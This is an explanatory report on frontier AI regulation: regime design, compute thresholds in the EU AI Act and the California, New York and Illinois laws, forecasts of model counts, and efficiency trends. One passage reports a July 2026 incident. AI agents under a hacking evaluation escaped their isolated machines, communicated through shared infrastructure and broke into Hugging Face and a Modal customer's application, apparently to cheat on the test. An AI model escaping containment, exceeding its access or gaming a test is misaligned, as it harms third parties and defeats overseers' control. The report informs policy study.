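# Regulating Frontier AI: Compute Thresholds, Licensing and Certification Compared with Banking and Telecommunications

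## What regulating an industry involves, and why frontier AI is disputed

Frontier AI refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists a California act in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a non-binding accord with President Trump that relies mostly on internal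 and external auditors. Congress had not settled which ideas to put into a statute when the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) on 4 December.

It is unsettled whether frontier AI companies should have to pass a test before each release, hold a licence, be audited, take on the duties of a telephone network, or only follow the law that already governs hospitals and lenders.

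### The five parts of a regime

A regulatory regime has up to five parts. The trigger is the test that decides whom the rules cover. Duties are what a covered company must do or stop doing. A gate requires the company to get permission before it acts, though many regimes have no gate and instead hold companies responsible afterwards. The supervisor, usually a public agency, checks whether companies carry out their duties. Sanctions are the consequences for companies that don't, such as fines, orders to stop, the loss of a permission and sometimes prosecution.

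A new medicine meets all five. A company comes under medicines law once it offers a substance to treat or prevent disease, so the trigger is the intended purpose. It must then run trials, manufacture to a set standard and report side effects. The gate is product approval, which is permission for a single product after a regulator has reviewed the evidence. In the United States, nobody may market the drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that it is safe and effective for a stated condition. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA supervises it by inspecting factories and collecting reports of harm, and can withdraw the approval or take the company to court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that getting through the American or European system typically takes seven to eight years.

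In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) looked at how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and found that each regime grew as harms came to light. They see this as a reason to set up an AI regulator early and adjust it later. They do not consider voluntary schemes a substitute for a public regulator with real enforcement powers.

The five parts also make it easy to spot what an AI proposal leaves out. California's act has duties but no gate, and its central duty is weaker than it may look, because a developer can publish a safety framework without having a good one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework leaves much of the trigger and the supervisor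 undefined. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint is far more specific about preemption (federal law displacing state law) than about how to define thresholds, how to measure models, or which institutions would assess them.

### One model, thousands of uses

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers start with random values and run a huge amount of text and other data through the model, adjusting the numbers after each batch so that it predicts the data a little better. This takes months on many thousands of specialised chips. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute, which several laws use to determine when their rules apply. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, developers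 give the model practical tasks, such as fixing a program, and reinforce behaviour that scores well. The model can then work as an agent, operating a computer to carry out tasks with many steps.

Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an app or an API, a connection that lets other firms' software send requests to the model, with the firms paying by use. The developer can then watch for abuse, cut off a customer or take the model down. A developer that publishes the weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model, permanently gives up that control. Some models are built for research and never released outside the company, so a rule that applies only from release would not cover them.

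None of these steps sets a specific purpose. The FDA judges a drug for a stated condition, but an AI model can be used through the same API to summarise contracts for one customer, debug a payroll system for another and answer a third's question about a rash. Davies and Smakman note that assurance about an AI system in one setting may reveal little about how it will work in another. A regulator therefore has to decide first whether to regulate the model, the company that built it or how people use it, and most of the dispute over frontier AI stems from that choice.

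Use-based regulation applies lending law to lenders and medical law to hospitals, whatever software they use, and places no rules on the model itself. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this approach, recommending that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely instead on industry-led standards and existing agencies with expertise in their sectors. One advantage is that a banking regulator already knows what a bad loan looks like. But some dangers don't belong to any sector, such as breaking into computers, which no agency supervises as an industry. A model also has the ability to do this before any customer has chosen a use for it. The framework calls for national security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and plan for the risks, but it proposes no power for them to hold a model back.

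This is the case for regulating the model by testing its capabilities before public release. But if a model can do damage during training or while its developer is using it, a rule about released products comes too late, and the company looks like the better target. Legislators can combine these approaches. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have placed duties on large developers, using annual revenue above $500 million as one test of size. For three years, it would also have barred states from legislating on how companies build AI, while leaving them free to regulate how people use it. Critics replied that how companies build AI matters most for safety.

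### Harm and power

People who want these companies regulated have two quite different reasons, and the debate often runs them together.

The more familiar reason is that somebody may use a model to do damage, or that the model may do damage nobody intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety statement about the company's newest flagship model, divides cyber risk the same way, into malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

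The other reason is power. A company that controls something others cannot readily do without can set terms for them, even if its product harms no one. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three companies take nearly 90% of the revenue from selling models through APIs: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and API revenue leaves out the open-weight models that people run themselves, so the figure is a rough guide to dependence.) A start-up that builds on one of these models may also compete with the company that supplies it. Ramzanali (2026), in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate committee that model providers had become gatekeepers and should be subject to the old telecommunications rule that a provider must treat similarly placed customers the same.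 According to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, legislators reforming American telecommunications in 1996 faced the same choice between regulating a technology and regulating the power of those who held it. Amodei has a different worry about power, that a government or some other actor could use AI to seize or entrench control.

The two reasons for regulating call for different tools. To prevent harm, a government can require tests, security standards and incident reports, and can take the power to stop a release. To limit a firm's power over its customers, governments usually impose duties of equal treatment and restrict what else the firm may own. A provider could treat every customer equally and still sell a dangerous model, and passing every safety test would not make its customers any less dependent on it. The two aims can also conflict. For safety reasons, OpenAI decided to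 limit its new model's most advanced cyber functions at first to a small group of testers. A security company outside that group could see the same decision as OpenAI using its control over access to favour some companies over others.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For years much of the case about harm rested on forecasts. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the British government's AI Security Institute had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not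 say whether it could break into a well-defended network. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, the model in its September statement, rating it "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. The rating means, roughly, that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The evidence is OpenAI's own, and includes tests in which Astra turned new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks.

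A real break-in occurred between those two announcements. In July OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, on machines it believed were isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out, exchanged messages through shared infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. One agent also got into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. No human directed any of this. As far as OpenAI could reconstruct from the agents' written reasoning, their main motive was to cheat on the test. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. One team at OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem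 in early July had not learned of its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the company's technical report as a record of several missed warnings. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented it.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to shut the system down and report covered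 incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill would not require prior approval, but the department would supervise companies and could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

As described, the bill would probably not cover the incident that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems the company offers to third parties. The July break-in began during a test, and a model that OpenAI had never released did most of the damage.

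### Who wants what

By the middle of the summer the heads of the three leading developers had all published proposals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that they agreed outsiders should test frontier models before public release, but disagreed over who should have final authority. Amodei takes aviation safety as his model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, takes the body that polices American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI looks to the international nuclear inspectorate. Critics suspect all three of favouring rules that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford to follow.

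Other proposals start with audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants to make audits compulsory for every frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would combine independent audits with incident reports and vary the duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

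| Position | Who holds it | Is there a gate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency able to block releases | Amodei | Yes, after compulsory testing | Harm |
| An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Hassabis | Voluntary review first, compulsory later | Harm |
| Compulsory independent audits | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute; sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Not from an audit alone | Harm |
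| Utility-style duties of equal treatment | Ramzanali; Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | No | Power |
| Existing law, applied to uses | White House | Only where a sector already has one | Harm, sector by sector |

Some proposals fit more than one row of the table. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold federal charters, as national banks do. Her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require federal approval of high-risk systems to address the harm reason, and would ban owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on to address the power reason, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal fits none of the rows because it would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

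## How a training-compute threshold works

Whichever tool a government chooses, it must first decide which models to apply it to. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use the number of calculations that went into training a model as the trigger. This measure is appealing largely because a developer can work it out with a short multiplication.

### Counting the calculations

Training compute currently consists almost entirely of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance would then be the car's speed. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. 10²⁵ is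 a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

For a standard language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

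For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter, each token took 2.43 trillion operations, so the full training run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well short of the 10²⁶ that the American states use. A model of this size crosses the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

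The formula assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token, so N should be the number of parameters used per token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula gives an answer 20 times too high. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute and identifies a need for standard methods.

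The other way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, 5,300 of them would need ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40% of their top speed, it would take about 13,000 of them to reach the same total in ten weeks.

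People also disagree about which calculations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on general data. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance describes pre-training alone. When they wrote, fine-tuning (further training on more specific material) usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure again each time one of the many outside firms using a model fine-tuned it.

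The EU, by contrast, counts the compute used for anything meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to a recital to the AI Act. California also adds a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. The broader count looks wiser now than it did in 2024, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning. But it can still miss large improvements, since Heim and Koessler acknowledge that those made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute and may use hardly any. They propose leaving a margin by setting the threshold below the level that causes concern.

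### The laws that use a threshold

| Law | Threshold | Second test | Main duties and enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers can contest the result; the Commission can add models below the line | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure. Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
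| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. Fines up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
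| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

The EU's fines are much larger than the American ones. For a company with revenue of $500 million, an EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for one violation, and the gap widens as revenue grows.

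### How the EU rules work

The AI Act also has a lower threshold than the one in the table, used to establish whether a model is general-purpose at all. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models that used 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models of that size, and possibly another 126. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with an earlier draft, which would have set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

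The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of society-wide harm. A model meets the Act's test if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, but can then present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account its parameters, training data and number of users.

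A company that modifies someone else's model can also take on the duties of a developer. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, as explained in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so very few modifiers would qualify. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk becomes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is slightly odd, because a company that can't find out how much compute Llama used faces a threshold nearly four times lower than a company that can.

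For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce the duties on frontier developers. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and it reports that most have signed a code of practice on how to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line (Mondaq, *AI Act Implementation*).

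The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. One covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

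The Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation, and Heim and Koessler think the Act's wording requires it to do so. Since "high-impact" means as capable as the most advanced models, and these keep improving, a fixed number will gradually cover models that no longer meet the definition. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. It does not appear to have changed the figure since.

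The Commission does not seem to have revised its guidance on scope either. Mayer Brown (2026) gives a date of 18 July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose AI, but the Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, so the year is probably a mistake.

### Where the American figure came from

The states took the 10²⁶ threshold from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The order required developers of models above that threshold to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds were set with future models in mind. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model above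 10²⁶.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same number but also required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million for a model to meet the threshold. SB 53 dropped the cost test. It applies its basic duties to any developer above 10²⁶ and uses revenue to determine which companies have additional duties. Like the EU, California provides for the number to become outdated. A state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to revise the definitions, but only the legislature can change the number.

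Illinois goes furthest of the three states by requiring yearly audits. California and New York rely heavily on what developers publish and report about themselves.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Pistillo and co-authors explain why a model's tested capabilities make a poor trigger for regulation, even though a law about dangerous models would ideally apply to those that turn out to be dangerous. Testers can reliably establish what a model can do only once it exists, so a developer could not tell beforehand whether the law would apply. Testers using different methods may reach different answers, and a small difference could decide whether the law applies. Test questions can leak into the training data and inflate the score. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test that would bring it under regulation.

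Developers plan large training runs in detail because the runs are so expensive, so they can estimate the total compute before they start. That allows a government to attach duties to training itself. Security is the clearest case, since a rule that applied only after testing would leave the model's weights exposed to theft until then.

Outsiders can also check the number. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so their records would let a regulator estimate the total without seeing the model's design or training data. This check is weaker for developers that own their data centres, because no independent supplier holds the records. The Joint Research Centre's collection also discusses undeclared training runs, which are harder to deal with because a regulator must first discover them. Pistillo and co-authors point out that the industry has no agreed standard for measuring, reporting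 or auditing compute.

Compute is also hard to understate by actually using less of it, because training with less compute and the same methods will produce a worse model, which is presumably less worrying. A company might still disguise how much it uses by splitting a training run between suppliers or moving part of it to another country, so some researchers want regulators to watch activity below the threshold too.

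The most politically important argument for a compute threshold is that it spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and for 10²⁵ about $7 million. They call their rental price rather optimistic, and the figures leave out staff and all the experiments before the final run. Even so, a well-funded start-up could afford $7 million. The cost is also falling, because the amount of computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. On that trend, reaching the EU's 10²⁵ threshold would cost around $3.5 million by mid-2026. University laboratories are probably still spared, but a fixed threshold protects small developers less each year, a problem the states' revenue tests do not have.

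### A first filter

A training-compute threshold makes sense only if compute is related to danger. More compute reduces a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, regularly enough that researchers describe the relationship with equations called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage because people can misuse them in more ways and rely on them more.

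The first step is the most reliable. The second is less so because abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores began to jump at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps mostly reflect tests that give no credit for near misses, but Pistillo and co-authors reply that often only the right answer is useful. The third step depends as much on outside conditions, such as how many people want to cause harm and how well institutions can respond, as on the model. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

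Some dangerous models need very little training compute. Pistillo and co-authors describe MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for new medicines. When researchers reversed its goal to search for poisons, it proposed tens of thousands in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. Any threshold for general-purpose models would be far too high to cover such a system, and a threshold low enough to include it would also cover a large part of ordinary science.

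For these reasons, both papers propose using compute only as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. This is a more limited proposal than critics sometimes attribute to them. The developer's further duties should depend on what the closer look finds. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the resulting duties should be. Notifying a regulator and testing the model are suitable duties at this stage. Strict safeguards can also start at the threshold as a precaution, provided the developer may drop them once tests show that they are unnecessary.

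Other fields of law already use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks they create. Regulators use the threshold to decide which platforms to examine, and reaching it does not in itself make a platform harmful.

Executive Order 14110 did well by this standard, since nearly everything it required was a report. The state laws mostly do too. An audit costs more than a report, but it is also a form of closer scrutiny. The EU Act is a harder case because it obliges developers to reduce risks and secure their models as soon as they cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this is acceptable if the code of practice varies the measures according to what evaluations find, and the right to contest the presumption also helps. Some American proposals gave the threshold a much larger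 role. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have used one to decide which models needed a licence before release.

The threshold also has to be set at the right level. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the most advanced models had been trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold therefore covered the leading models, while the American one covered only models trained with more compute than any yet known. A low threshold brings in harmless models and stretches regulators' resources. A high one may miss dangerous models, but it focuses attention on those whose abilities nobody has seen before. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper chips and reassuring experience with existing models are reasons to raise it. It isn't obvious in advance which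 reasons will prove stronger.

### How many models will be covered

The more models a threshold covers, the more staff a regulator needs to examine them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast the world's supply of computation for AI would grow. The compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a separate forecast based on chip production and spending was for 3.4-fold growth a year. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which they admit is a subjective choice, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of this supply would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.

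Kumar and Manning then divided the training share among models of different sizes. This split had been surprisingly regular in the past, and they assumed it would stay the same. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of all training compute, and those in the next band down took about 9%. They also had to guess how much of each year's total the largest model would use, and allowed anything from 5% to 50%. This guess affects the results a good deal, because a small share for the largest model implies many models of similar size. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values to get the ranges below.

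| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025, two of them above 10²⁶. If the median forecast is spread evenly over 2025, it gives 29 or 30 models for April, so it was on course, though this is only a few months of evidence. A year later, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which fits the forecast but doesn't test it closely.

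Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their 90% intervals. They had used those same years to fit the model, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. Some of the counts fell close to the edge of the interval, so the ranges are a better guide than the medians.

The number of models that EU regulators will have to deal with will differ from the forecast. Some of the forecast models will never be available in Europe, and it is uncertain whether the Act's definition covers image and video generators. But the medians probably run low because the database includes only notable models, and companies that heavily modify a model may add to the total. There may also be fewer companies than models, since a single developer may be responsible for several.

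The American states adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ that was meant for models that did not yet exist. The median forecast in the right-hand column puts two dozen models above it by the end of 2026. The threshold therefore no longer singles out models unlike any already built, although many of those above it will belong to the same few companies, and the revenue test limits which companies bear the heavier duties.

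One remedy would be to tie the threshold to the largest model trained so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan its staff around. The drawback is that a model would drop out of the rules once the largest model had moved far enough ahead, even if it was just as dangerous as before. A relative threshold therefore makes sense if the main worry is abilities nobody has seen yet. It makes less sense if the worry is that a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, because that danger depends little on how many better models there are.

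## Whether training compute still tracks danger

The case for a compute threshold is that more training compute makes a model more capable, and a more capable model is more dangerous, so a threshold will separate the dangerous models from the safe ones. Researchers disagree about whether this works. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favor thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them altogether because they consider compute a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

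When the EU drafted its AI Act, training compute was a fair guide to a model's capability. Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and larger runs reliably produced better models, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. But compute tracked capability only among models built with similar methods, and those methods have changed a good deal since.

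### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, with cleaner data, better training methods and better model designs. They usually express the gain as a yearly factor. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, an ability that takes C operations today will take this many in t years:

C / rᵗ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, cites a 2024 study estimating that training efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, another developer could reproduce the ability two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At sixfold a year, it would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below both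 thresholds.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years 1 month |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 year 3 months |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

The table goes up to fiftyfold because nobody knows the true rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) collects published estimates for pre-training that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess, which also covers post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives estimates above that best guess. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),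 which warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI. The paper draws trend lines through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and gets 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the lines are combined. This catch-up rate is at least the right thing to measure for a threshold, since it shows how soon others can reach an ability that somebody already has.

The estimates vary so much because the data are thin. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on one scale, describes a case where a careless reading would imply a 5¹²-fold (about 244 million-fold) improvement a year. Epoch's author also accepts that one of his papers may have overstated the rate by a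 factor of up to nine, because it assumed every laboratory had equally good methods.

It is also unclear what the yearly factor measures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an older type of language model with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. If most innovations behave like this, much of the measured progress comes from the growth in compute, and developers with small budgets gain less than the averages suggest. But the paper extrapolates to 10²³ operations from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸, a factor of 100,000.

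Even so, a fixed compute threshold won't stay useful for long. If training efficiency only doubled each year, the slow end of Epoch's range, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in a little over three years.

### What the count misses

The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind raised three problems with adding up operations. Some operations improve a model far more than others, some are not counted, and a model's abilities in use depend on much besides its training.

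The clearest case of unequal operations is reasoning training, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI probably built from it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The article's guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. It suggests that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

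The evidence from o1 is early and not very clean, because OpenAI has not published how much compute o1 took or confirmed which model it started from. The tested version also used more compute on each answer, so its scores combine the effects of training and of that extra compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a better comparison, because there are scores for the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics exam, rose from 10% to 71%, and the reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the pre-training. Adding a fifth to a model's training compute moves it only a small part of the way between thresholds that are ten times apart.

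*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that reinforcement learning and the compute spent on answering have both grown in relative importance, and it warns against tying rules to one way of using compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch did not expect the same of GPT-6. The EU and California count reinforcement learning as training compute, so their totals will include it as its share grows, but they still give every operation the same weight.

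Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", causes a different problem. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Rules usually count only the student's training run, not the much larger one that produced the teacher. The EU does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pre-training compute.

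Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Its best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
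| Qwen student, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the mathematical ability but did little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions. Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill, which should worry regulators because someone planning harm may need only one.

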